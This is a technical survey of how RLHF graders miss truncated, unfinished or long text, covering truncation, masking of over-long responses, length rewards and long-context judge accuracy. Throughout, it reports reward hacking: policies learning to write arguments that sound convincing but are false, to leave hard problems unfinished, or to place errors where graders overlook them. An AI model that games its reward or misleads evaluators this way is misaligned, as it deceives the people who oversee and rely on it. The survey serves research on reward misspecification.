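In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy, although Llama 2 accepts 4,096. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. That judgment is probably a fair guide, because GPT-4o could answer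 at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full story.

The reward models received even less. During training, the code gave them the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. No limit forced the code to leave the story out, so this is omission rather than truncation.

In the notation for blind spots, $T$ removed the story from the prompt $x$, so an argument earned the same reward whether or not it was true of the story. The part of a response past an input limit gets no consistent push in any direction, but here every word of the argument counted towards the reward. Training could therefore make the argument sound better, with almost no check on whether it was true.

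The policy's behaviour fits this account. When Fluri and colleagues repeated the original training, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the policies gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of their answers. The published checkpoint from before reinforcement learning already favoured one letter, answering B 88.5% of the time.

The researchers then repaired the setup for the general reward model by giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switching to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and having the policy argue before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy had ended at about 50%, which is chance with two choices. In the appendix, the repaired run's accuracy is 36% before training and 70% after. The 36% may be below chance because the researchers counted responses without a readable answer as wrong.

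The ICLR Blogposts re-analysis attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of its experiments contradicts this. The researchers kept Llama 3.1 and the other changes, but cut the policy's stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy fell to little better than chance, so the story mattered for learning the task. But accuracy did not decline as the reward rose, so the run did not show reward hacking as the researchers had defined it. The newer model or the changed prompt may have prevented the decline, and the researchers did no further runs to separate the two.

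If reward hacking is defined broadly, as raising the grader's score without doing the task better, then a rising reward with accuracy still near chance looks a lot like reward hacking. By that definition, the missing text was enough to cause hacking with either model, but only the original setup also made the policy slightly less accurate.

Wen and colleagues replied that the setup was realistic. They had withheld the story to imitate people who lack time to check long documents, and they noted that truncation is common in popular training frameworks. They maintain that the deception was unintended. The first author also pointed to earlier experiments in which human judges had no access to the full story.

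The comparison with people is only partly convincing. The judges in the earlier experiments had other aids, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' own study had the passage, though only for three minutes. The paper also mentions neither the cut nor the omission, so its readers could not tell that the policy usually lacked the facts. Still, a grader could realistically lack the source document, for example when a judge scores a summary without the original. The experiment shows what can happen then, whether or not the omission was deliberate.

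It is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or test the reward model trained on judgments of arguments. In the programming task, the original study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions at 384 tokens. It also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard for people to check. The re-analysis did not test how much either limit contributed.

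### Why a benchmark may miss a cut

Missing text often doesn't lower a reward model's benchmark score. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) shortened the responses in preference datasets, trained reward models on what remained and tested them on RewardBench. With Skywork, a dataset of 80,000 pairs, the model trained on full responses scored 75.85%. The model trained on only the first 40% of each response scored 76.35%, and the one trained on the first quarter scored 69.92%.

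This is probably because the start of a response usually shows whether it is the better one. If one response to the question of whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger gives the right answer in its first sentence and the other gives the wrong one, the explanations that follow add little information for a reward model. The effect also appeared in a dataset of human-written responses, where the score fell only from 70.1% with the full text to 67.1% with the first quarter.

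In the Skywork experiment, the overall score changed less than the scores for individual categories. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% with full responses to 70.4% with only the first 40% of each response, but accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%, which offset the loss. With UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, the overall score dropped at every step, from 73.9% with full text to 63.6% with a quarter of it. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened text may improve the metrics while moving models further from what people want.

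These experiments truncated the responses in the training data, but the reward models then scored complete responses. The results don't show that a grader can safely ignore the last 60% of what a policy writes. Nobody had written the endings in the preference data to exploit a length limit, so the opening of a response was a good guide to the rest. A policy in training could weaken that connection, because its reward would depend on the opening alone.

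A benchmark can also miss the problem because its responses are short. *LongRM* (2025) describes RewardBench as a short-context evaluation, and a limit of 2,000 tokens has no effect on a pair of 300-token responses. If the deciding difference comes after the cutoff in 5% of a benchmark's pairs, and accuracy on those pairs falls from 76% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 1.3 percentage points. Interconnects describes errors of 1% to 3% as unavoidable in scores of this kind, so the drop could be mistaken for noise.

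A benchmark may use different truncation settings from the training run. RewardBench's tool now passes the full text to the reward model, so a developer could measure good accuracy with it and then train a policy with code that cuts every response at 2,000 tokens.

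## Responses stopped by the generation limit

A response that reaches the generation limit may break off in the middle of a calculation, before it gives an answer. Unlike text cut off by an input limit, the rest of the response was never written, so a better grader would not help. Whoever sets up the training has to decide how much reward to give an unfinished response.

The decision can affect a large share of the data. Some reasoning models write more than 10,000 tokens on a competition problem, and developers often set a much lower limit to save compute. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of the responses hit the 3,072-token limit at the start of training. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), roughly 40% hit a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

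Whether a reward of zero for an unfinished response is a grading error depends on the limit users will have. If they will have the same limit as in training, the response is useless to them and zero is fair. But developers may train with a limit of 8K tokens and then test the model with 32K. In that case, zero is a false negative for a response that would have reached the right answer at token 9,000.

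### Zero reward, masking or a graded penalty

The simplest choice is to give truncated responses no special treatment. A rule-based verifier finds no final answer and returns the same reward as for a wrong one. This reward is often 0, but *DAPO* (ByteDance, 2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, uses −1. Both values give the same advantages under GRPO, because its formula cancels the offset and scale of the rewards. A negative reward for truncation makes a difference only if it is lower than the reward for a wrong answer.

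*DAPO* argues that this rule adds noise, since it can punish sound reasoning just for being long. The rule makes every token of an unfinished response less likely, including those in correct steps. But the paper also observes that very long responses often contain gibberish and repeated words, which deserve a low reward. *Cliff* (2026), which introduces a method for rewarding the individual steps of a solution, reports that training was stable only when over-long responses counted as entirely wrong.

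Masking leaves unfinished responses out of the update, so training makes their tokens neither more nor less likely. In early masking, the trainer drops the unfinished responses before computing the group's mean and standard deviation. In late masking, the trainer computes advantages from all the responses, then sets the advantages of the unfinished responses to zero. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, the manual for a training library, lists an option, off by default, to exclude unfinished responses from the loss.

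A graded penalty lowers the reward gradually as a response approaches the limit. *DAPO* adds this term to the reward for correctness:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1, & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Here $|y|$ is the response length in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the generation limit and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the zone in which the penalty grows. *DAPO* used a limit of 20,480 tokens and a zone of 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. It is −0.5 at 18,432 and −1 at the limit.

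A right answer that finishes exactly at the limit earns 1 − 1 = 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. An unfinished response earns −2. The code in verl's *Recipe* (2025) multiplies the penalty by an adjustable factor, set to 1 in the example. With a factor above 2, a right answer close to the limit could score lower than a short wrong one.

### Eight responses, three of them unfinished

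Suppose the limit is 20,480 tokens and the policy writes eight responses to one problem. Three are right, two are wrong and three hit the limit without an answer. Two of the right responses have 12,000 tokens and the other has 18,432. The wrong ones have 13,000 tokens each. The table gives the GRPO advantages under each rule.

| Responses | Unfinished counts as wrong | Early masking | Late masking | Graded penalty |
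|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 12,000 tokens | +1.21 | +0.73 | +1.21 | +1.26 |
| 1 right, 18,432 tokens | +1.21 | +0.73 | +1.21 | +0.89 |
| 2 wrong, 13,000 tokens | −0.72 | −1.10 | −0.72 | −0.23 |
| 3 unfinished | −0.72 | 0 | 0 | −0.98 |

When unfinished responses count as wrong, the rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a sample standard deviation of 0.52. Early masking keeps only the five finished responses, whose rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.55. With the graded penalty, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5, −1, −1, −2, −2 and −2, with a mean of −0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.33.

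Both kinds of masking score an unfinished response higher than a wrong answer. The gap is larger under early masking, where a wrong answer gets −1.10 and an unfinished response gets 0. If all five finished responses had been right, early masking would have produced no update, even though three of the eight responses had failed to finish.

As a side effect of the graded penalty, the unfinished responses lower the mean so much that a wrong answer gets only −0.23. In a group like this one, much of the training signal is about length, and training only weakly discourages wrong answers.

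The rules also affect response length differently. According to the analysis in *Cliff*, GRPO pushes towards longer responses only if the right responses in a group are longer on average than the wrong ones. The right responses here average 14,144 tokens. If unfinished responses count as wrong, the wrong ones average 17,488 tokens, so GRPO pushes towards shorter responses. Early masking removes the unfinished responses, which lowers the average for wrong ones to 13,000 tokens, so GRPO pushes towards longer responses instead.

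### Skywork-OR1 and the 8K limit

He and colleagues developed Skywork-OR1, a family of reasoning models, from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. They trained in stages and raised the generation limit at each one. In the first stage, with a limit of 8K tokens, they gave unfinished responses a reward of zero.

Training accuracy, which counted unfinished responses as wrong, rose from the start, at first because the share of unfinished responses dropped steeply. But accuracy on finished responses fell sharply over the first 100 steps before it began to rise slowly. In the arithmetic experiments, policies responded to planted false negatives in the same order.

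To explain it, He and colleagues split the expected reward for a prompt into two factors. Let $p$ be the chance that a response finishes within the limit and $q$ the accuracy of the responses that finish. Unfinished responses earn nothing, so the expected reward is

$$J = p \times q$$

If $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while $q$ falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the reward still rises, from 0.42 to 0.54. $q$ can fall even if the reasoning hasn't become worse. When attempts at hard problems start to finish, they enter the average and can lower it.

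He and colleagues wanted the policy to improve its answers instead of merely shortening them, so they tried both kinds of masking. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under each rule, with 256 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. A short derivation shows what to expect. Without masking, the expected update points in the direction

$$\nabla(pq) = p\,\nabla q + q\,\nabla p$$

The first term improves the finished answers and the second makes finishing more likely. With masking, only finished responses contribute, and the trainer subtracts some baseline $b$ from each of their rewards. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the expected update becomes

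$$\nabla(pq) - b\,\nabla p = p\,\nabla q + (q - b)\,\nabla p$$

Under early masking, $b$ is the average reward of the finished responses, which is $q$. The second term vanishes, so nothing pushes the policy to finish. Under late masking, $b$ is the average over all responses, $pq$, so the second term becomes $q(1-p)\nabla p$ and still pushes the policy to finish. With 40% of responses unfinished, this push is 40% as strong as in unmasked training, and it weakens as more responses finish.

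The experimental results are consistent with this. With early masking, accuracy on finished responses kept rising, but the share of unfinished responses grew steadily and overall training accuracy fell. Late masking gave results between those of early masking and no masking.

The derivation shows only that early masking does not reward finishing, so $p$ can still change, and the growth in unfinished responses could be a side effect of learning to avoid wrong answers. Suppose a simplified policy can only answer correctly, answer wrongly or run past the limit. On average, early masking raises the log-odds score of a right answer and lowers that of a wrong answer by the same amount, while leaving the score for running over unchanged. If wrong answers are more common than right ones, they lose more probability than right answers gain, and the difference goes to running over. If right answers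 are more common, the share of unfinished responses shrinks. The effect would therefore be worst on hard problems.

He and colleagues say the result appears to be "a form of reward hacking". The label partly fits, because early masking makes the update improve accuracy on finished responses rather than overall accuracy, and a policy can raise that number by failing to finish the problems it would have got wrong. But in most reward hacking the measured reward rises. Here the verifier's average reward fell during the run, so anyone who watched the ordinary reward curve would have noticed.

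The masked policy might still have become better at reasoning, with the 8K limit hiding the improvement. He and colleagues checked this by testing the policies on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, with a limit of 32K tokens, which few responses reach. All three policies had the same accuracy, so the better answers within 8K tokens had not carried over to the longer limit. He and colleagues suggest that masking may have shrunk the effective batch, since each step learned from fewer responses as more went unfinished. This could explain why accuracy at 32K did not improve, but not why the share of unfinished responses grew.

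The unmasked policy used far fewer tokens. In the main run, which also had no masking, the first stage cut the average AIME 2024 response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 under a 32K-token test limit, with comparable accuracy. He and colleagues therefore left masking out of their final method.

### Where masking helped

Other groups have reached different conclusions. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) compared masking unfinished responses with punishing them in four successive stages of mathematics training. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B models on mathematics with several generation limits. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied programming and masked only some of the unfinished responses.

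| Work | Task | Generation limit | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Mathematics | 8K | No gain when tested at 32K |
| Liu and colleagues (NVIDIA) | Mathematics | 8K | Clear gain |
| | | 16K | Smaller gain |
| | | 24K | Almost no difference |
| | | 32K | Worse than punishment |
| Liu and colleagues (Alibaba) | Mathematics | 8K | Clear gain |
| | | 20K | Little gain |
| *DAPO* | Mathematics | 16K to 20K | AIME 2024 score rose from 30 to 36 |
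| Li and colleagues | Programming | 8K by default | Masking everything gave a fast rise, then a fall; partial masking ended highest |

The NVIDIA and Alibaba results suggest that masking matters less as the limit rises. A likely reason is that an 8K limit stops many responses that are making progress and would have been correct with more room, so punishing them creates false negatives. About 30% of responses exceeded 8K at the start of the NVIDIA run. The Alibaba team found that at 20K, more of the unfinished responses were repeating themselves or would never have stopped.

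*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. When the researchers doubled the test limit from 32K to 64K tokens, the share of unfinished responses hardly changed. Penalizing responses that overrun the limit is therefore rarely unfair, since most would not have reached an answer even with twice the space.

The advantage of punishment at 32K is less certain for mathematics than for code. On AIME 2024, the NVIDIA policy scored 71.4% after training with punishment and 70.2% with masking. Random sampling alone gives scores on this test a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the 1.2-point gap could be chance. The gap was larger on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, where the policy scored 48.0% with punishment and 45.1% with masking, although this stage trained only on mathematics.

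Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA also repeated the tests with 64K tokens per response. The policy trained with masking still scored lower, which is evidence against the idea that masking prepares a policy for longer limits. The gap halved to 0.6 points on AIME 2024 and stayed at about 3 on LiveCodeBench v6. Part of the mathematics advantage of training without masking therefore probably came from shorter answers that fitted within 32K.

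Nobody has explained why masking helped at 8K for NVIDIA and Alibaba but not for Skywork. The three started from different models and used different prompts. The timing of the masking could matter too, because early masking removes all of the incentive to finish, while late masking removes only part of it. NVIDIA's description of masking out the whole sample fits either version.

Reports also conflict on how masking affects response length. In the Skywork runs, policies trained with masking shortened their responses less than the one trained without it. The Alibaba team found that masking made responses longer at 20K but shorter at 8K. It also found that masking reduced repetition. When the team trained the instruction-following Qwen3-8B without masking, a growing proportion of the unfinished responses repeated text without stopping. With masking, that proportion fell and stayed low. The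 team concludes that the policy learned better when to end a response. But because the proportion covers only unfinished responses, it would also fall if masking led more sound responses to run over the limit while the number of repetitive ones stayed the same.

The gain from masking in *DAPO* also needs careful interpretation. *DAPO* started from plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and added its techniques in sequence. Masking raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36, and the graded penalty later raised it from 38 to 41. But according to verl's guide to the method, most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without masking because it overlaps with the graded penalty. A reproduction with verl's code, which leaves masking out, scored 52%. So masking improved on plain punishment in that setting, but the method did not need it once the graded penalty was in place.

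### The case against masking

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* (2026), the blogger kalomaze argues that masking and the graded penalty do not overlap at all, because the penalty discourages long responses and masking removes a reason to avoid them. Users do not filter out responses that run too long, so a policy trained with masking learns from a different distribution than the one it will produce in use. Harder problems tend to need longer reasoning, so masking removes data mainly from the problems where the policy has most to learn.

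As an example, kalomaze points to Open-R1, a Hugging Face project whose developers called masking essential for stability. The developers later found that rewards kept rising while results on separate tests got worse. They traced this to batch size, and reported that the problem went away when they increased the batch from 32 prompts to 128. kalomaze thinks the published curves show some runs with larger batches starting to decline too, but concedes that too many other factors varied to prove that masking was responsible. The two explanations are compatible, because masking leaves fewer responses to learn from in each batch, as He and colleagues suspected in their own runs, and a larger batch would make up for some of the loss.

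kalomaze also objects to late masking in particular, because the unfinished responses still affect the group's mean after the trainer has excluded them from the update. This is inconsistent, but it has a useful consequence. It lowers the baseline, so finished responses get higher advantages, and late masking keeps some of the pressure to finish that early masking loses. The claim that masking is an absence of pressure is exactly true only of early masking.

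### Masking only some responses

Li and colleagues looked for a compromise in programming tasks. Their rule sets the advantage of a response to zero only if it passes four tests:

- It has reached the generation limit.
- It is either correct or incomplete, so the evaluator has not found a wrong answer in it.
- Its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them.
- A random draw selects it, with a probability that the developer chooses.

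The third test is meant to ensure that repetitive responses are still penalized, but as described it will miss many of them. It catches a passage that repeats every 64 tokens, because the passage matches the text 128 tokens earlier. A passage that repeats every 50 tokens doesn't match at that distance, so the test treats it as non-repetitive.

More masking made the policy's responses lengthen faster and vary less. Masking only 30% of the eligible responses produced growth in length comparable to masking all of them. Test performance peaked early and then fell rapidly with full masking, but rose more slowly to a higher peak when a smaller share was masked. Li and colleagues report better final performance with the conditional rule than with full masking or none.

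Their headline scores do not isolate the effect of the mask. On LiveCodeBench v6, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a 4K limit scored 23.3% with their full method and 20.4% with a DAPO baseline. Besides the mask, the full method included a different way of choosing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the policy's responses are.

### Does a short limit do lasting harm?

A policy trained to finish within 8K tokens may learn to abandon long arguments. He et al. tested this by training one policy with a 16K limit throughout and another with an 8K limit that rose to 16K at step 540. As soon as the limit rose, the second policy wrote longer responses and its accuracy increased. Both policies reached about 60% on AIME 2024. Starting at 8K saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

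The NVIDIA team found that training first with a short limit even improved the final score. During training at 8K tokens, average response length fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and the score on AIME 2025 dropped from 48.4% to 44.6%. But after further training at 16K, this model reached 56.7%, while one that had skipped the 8K stage levelled off at 51.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the original model had learned to imitate the reasoning of a much larger one, and that it learned a more compact style under the short limit.

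Li and colleagues report the opposite for programming. Policies that started with a low limit wrote shorter and less varied responses even after the limit rose. The damage grew with the length of the first stage, and when that stage was long enough, the policies hardly recovered.

Differences between the starting models may explain the disagreement. The Skywork and NVIDIA policies began with long responses that contained unnecessary material, while the models in the programming experiments began with shorter ones. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 16.1% on LiveCodeBench whether it could write 4K tokens or 8K, so it rarely needed the extra space. A low limit prevents such a model from learning to reason at greater length. The difference between mathematics and programming could also contribute, and no experiment has separated the two effects.

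### A bonus for length

A reward for longer responses can drive a policy into the limit. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, reproduced a reward that earlier researchers had proposed to encourage longer reasoning:

$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} + R_{\text{correct}}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response, and $R_{\text{correct}}$ is the reward for a correct answer. Responses grew much longer, and by step 54 the policy failed to finish 52.9% of its responses within the 3,072-token generation limit. Accuracy fell sharply.

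The formula can give a higher reward for running over the limit than for answering. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward, and a finished response uses a fraction $x$ of the limit and is right with probability $a$. Its average reward is $x + a$. A response that fills the whole limit without answering gets a reward of 1, so running over gives a higher average reward whenever $a$ is less than $1 - x$. If a finished response would use half the limit, this applies to any problem the policy solves less than half the time.

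Xin and colleagues replaced the straight line with a curve that rises to a peak and then falls. With $x = L/L_{\max}$ and the peak at $x = p$, where $p$ is now a setting between 0 and 1, the length reward is

$$R_{\text{l}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2, & 0 \le x \le p \\[8pt] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x - p}{1 - p}\right)^2, & p < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

They set $p$ to 0.5, so a response that used half the limit earned 1 and one that used all of it earned −1. A response also needed a valid answer format to receive a positive total reward, so most responses that stopped before an answer could not earn a positive total.

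Few responses then hit the limit. The reward did not depend on whether an answer was correct, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8% on three mathematics benchmarks after training with it, compared with 53.0% after training with a correctness reward. The difference is small, and on AIME 2024 it was two problems.

The position of the peak mattered mainly at the extremes. Values of $p$ from 0.4 to 0.8 gave similar accuracy. At 1.0, long responses were not penalized, and response length quickly approached the limit again. At 0.1, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy rose at first and then declined. Even with the default setting, the policy sometimes repeated phrases and kept switching between approaches on hard problems. Xin and colleagues describe this as a possible way of exploiting the length reward.

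## Long texts that fit but are misjudged

A grader can receive every token of a long text and still give little weight to the part that matters. Raising the input limit does not help, because the whole text already fits. The long text can be the context, such as a document that the response is about, or the response itself. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from fixed test sets, where researchers compare a grader's choices with known answers without training a policy. The evidence that graders prefer long responses also includes training runs.

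### Accuracy on long contexts

*LongRM* introduced Long-RewardBench, a benchmark with contexts of up to 128K tokens. Each item has a question, a context, two to four responses and a reference ranking. The researchers took questions with known answers from existing datasets, had several models respond, and ranked the responses with automatic metrics, such as word overlap with a reference summary. To get a worse response from the same model, they added thousands of distracting tokens to the context or cut part of it. The worse response can look like the better one, so a grader may need the context to judge which is better.

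The first test of four judges used questions about a single document and synthetic reasoning problems, with 150 pairs at each of seven lengths. With less than 1K tokens of context, the best judge, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, chose correctly on nearly all the document questions. At 4K tokens, all four judges fell below 50%, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. Size made little difference, since Qwen3-8B did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter judges.

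The full benchmark gives a more mixed picture. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model chose the better response.

| Judge | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

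Llama-3.3-70B was one of the four judges that fell below 50% at 4K in the first test, yet it scored 74.9% at that length here. The drop at 4K therefore depends on the task. The rise at 128K may also partly reflect the tasks, because the longest contexts include no safety or citation questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 50% on both.

### Scores below chance

A judge that guesses gets half of the pairs right, so guessing can't explain a score of 0.8%. The usual cause is a missing or unreadable verdict, which counts as wrong. If a judge gives a valid verdict on a share $v$ of the pairs and is right on a share $a$ of those, its score is

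$$\text{score} = v \times a$$

In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), the grader d1-ultra chose the better response in 73.8% of the 151 Long-RewardBench pairs it judged. It gave no verdict on another 92 because it accepts only 32K tokens. Counting those as wrong lowers its accuracy to 45.9% (151/243 × 0.738), slightly worse than guessing. Gemma 2 accepts about 8K tokens, which probably explains its zeros in the table. An input limit doesn't explain the result for Con-J-Qwen2-7B, which scored only 27.4% at 16K despite having a 32K window.

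*LongRM* attributes most of the below-chance scores to badly formatted output and describes two patterns of failure. In one, the judge ignores the required format or gives a verdict with no basis in the context. In the other, the explanation contradicts the verdict, for example by favoring response A when the verdict is B. A parser can't detect the second pattern because the verdict is readable.

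Huang and colleagues tested three fine-tuned judges on long responses. The judges gave fewer invalid verdicts when they chose the best of four responses than when they scored them one at a time.

| Judge | Invalid when scoring | Invalid when choosing | Correct when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B | 46.7% | 23.3% | 51.6% |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 71.2% | 7.9% | 57.3% |
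| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 68.8% | 25.1% |

Skywork-Critic scored 25.1%, about what guessing would give (25%), but only 31.2% of its verdicts were valid. If the invalid ones counted as wrong, it was right in about 80% of the cases where its verdict was valid, although those cases may have been easier. Huang and colleagues think fine-tuning on pairs left the judges unable to follow instructions for other formats.

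Even valid scores can fail to distinguish between long responses. GPT-4o identified the best response 60.9% of the time when it chose among the responses, but only 41.1% when it scored each one separately, largely because it often gave several responses the same score, which the test counted as an error. In GRPO, the policy would get no learning signal from the reward if all the responses in a group had the same score.

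### Does the grader use the context?

To find out why judges fail on long contexts, *LongRM* examined the tokens that contained the relevant facts. It measured how often these tokens were among those with the highest attention weights, which determine how much information a model draws from each earlier token, and used gradients to estimate how much they contributed to the output. The relevant tokens scored high on contribution but low on attention, and *LongRM* concludes that the model attends to the wrong text. That doesn't quite follow, because the model did not ignore tokens that contributed strongly to its output.

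Removing the context is a more direct test. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversation dataset and deleted increasing amounts of each conversation, starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full context, 71.9% with the last half, 68.5% with the last tenth and 61.8% with the last 3%. In another test, they edited a conversation so that a good response no longer suited it, and the reward for that response rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95.

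The deletion test's results partly reflect the data. The last turn usually contains the request, and Dou and colleagues found that most of the information needed to judge a response was near the end, so a person might also lose little by skipping the rest. Dou and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned from this pattern to neglect earlier text, which would make its scores less accurate whenever an early instruction mattered.

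Unlike most work on long texts, they also trained policies. Their method, AttnRM, has a language model mark the relevant parts of the context and adds a term to the reward model's training that increases attention to them. On summarization, the policy trained with AttnRM won 62% of comparisons against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 29%. On requests for help in dialogue, it won 38% and lost 22%. A reward model that makes better use of the context can thus produce a better policy. They did not test whether the policy trained with the ordinary reward model had learned to exploit that model's neglect of the context.

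### Stretching the window and retraining the judge

An obvious remedy is to extend the length a judge can handle. *LongRM* tried two ways to extend Con-J-Qwen2-7B from 32K to 128K tokens. The first, YaRN, needs no training. The model represents a token's position by rotating its internal vectors through angles that grow with the position, and YaRN rescales these angles so that distant positions fall within the range the model has learned. The second was fine-tuning on long texts.

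YaRN and fine-tuning both improved long-context accuracy somewhat but made the judge clearly worse on RewardBench, where the texts are short. The paper describes this as a trade-off between adapting to one length and generalizing. YaRN probably hurts short-text accuracy because its rescaling also changes how the model represents some distances between nearby tokens. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and a model trained mainly on long texts can lose some of its skill with short ones.

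The researchers' own method mixes short examples into the training data and has two stages. The first stage needs reliable verdicts on long contexts, which even strong models struggle to give, so the researchers pick out the relevant passages and have a strong model judge the responses from those alone. They then put the discarded passages back until the context reaches the target length. If the relevant passages of a 100K-token document add up to 2K tokens, the strong model reads only those 2K, and the judge in training must learn to reach the same verdict from all 100K. The verdict remains valid as long as the selection missed nothing important.

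The second stage targets contradictions between explanation and verdict. Several strong models score each response separately and explain their scores. The verdict with the most agreement becomes the label. Training then makes explanations that support this verdict more likely than those that conflict with it.

After both stages, Con-J-Qwen2-7B's average on Long-RewardBench rose from 27.5 to 43.7 and Qwen3-8B's from 31.3 to 43.9, both above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9. Con-J-Qwen2-7B's RewardBench score hardly changed, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 81.5 to 78.1.

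Nearly all of Con-J's gain on pairs came at lengths where it had been far below chance. Its accuracy rose from 0.8% to 73.9% at 128K but stayed at 65.4% at 4K. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the judge learning to give a readable verdict after a long input. Reward models that output a number can't fail this way, and the same data improved two of them by only about two points. *LongRM* gives other reasons for the small gain, including that both were already accurate.

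The researchers then used the retrained Con-J to choose the better of two responses to each of 4,000 prompts and fine-tuned a model on its choices. The model improved on LongBench, a set of long-context tasks, whereas choices by an ordinary short-context reward model gave no effective guidance. This is a milder test of the grader than reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps adapting to the grader.

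### Where an error sits in a response

Huang and colleagues built Long-form RewardBench to study long responses rather than long contexts. The better responses average 3,208 tokens and the worse ones 2,741, and some exceed 30,000. A reward model with only 3 billion parameters scored highest, at 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 74.6%. Judges did much better than most reward models at mathematics, probably because a judge can work through the steps before deciding. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2%, while most reward models scored about 70%.

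GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels, except in mathematics. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that using these labels to test judges is circular, since a judge can score well by sharing the labeling models' biases.

The test with planted false statements avoids this objection because the researchers know which response contains the error. They also ran a version with harmful statements. For each of 100 prompts, Gemini 2.5 wrote responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers used one insertion point for the planted statement per 1,000 tokens, which gives 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 3,600 pairs for each kind of error, or 7,200 in all.

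GPT-4o was weak in the middle of a response, and it also became less accurate as responses grew longer. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was less affected by length. It was most accurate when the error was near the end and least accurate when the error was early, even though the opening is often enough to tell which of two ordinary responses is better. Huang and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to focus on later text because both texts in a training pair begin with the same prompt. Dou and colleagues found a neglect of early context, which fits this explanation.

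If a reward model is worse at detecting errors in one part of a response, training would penalize errors there less. Suppose it prefers the sound response in 90% of pairs with a late error but only 60% of pairs with an early one. The sound response then wins by 80 percentage points when the error is late and by 20 when it is early, so training would still discourage early errors, but more weakly. A policy that can't avoid a false claim could raise its average reward by making the claim earlier, if its responses vary enough for training to reinforce the earlier placement. This is an inference, because Huang and colleagues did not train a policy.

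Tests of two graders can show that such weak positions exist, but not how common they are. GPT-4o and the Skywork model differ in size, training data and base model as well as in type, so the contrast between them may not hold for judges and reward models in general. With 100 pairs for each combination of length, position and kind of error, chance can easily move a result by five points. Inserted sentences also differ from many natural errors, which affect the text that follows.

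Another experiment supports the difference in sensitivity to length. Huang and colleagues divided 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained both types of grader on each. The reward models performed about equally well whichever group they were trained on, while the generative graders tended to do better when trained on longer texts. The researchers did not repeat the position test on these graders.

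### Newer judges

The strongest recent models do not show the collapse at 4K. On Subramanian's 243 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 81.3% overall, with 83.1% at 4K and 80.5% at 32K. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning scored 71.8% overall. Only 17 pairs had contexts of about 64K tokens, which is too few to measure accuracy reliably at that length.

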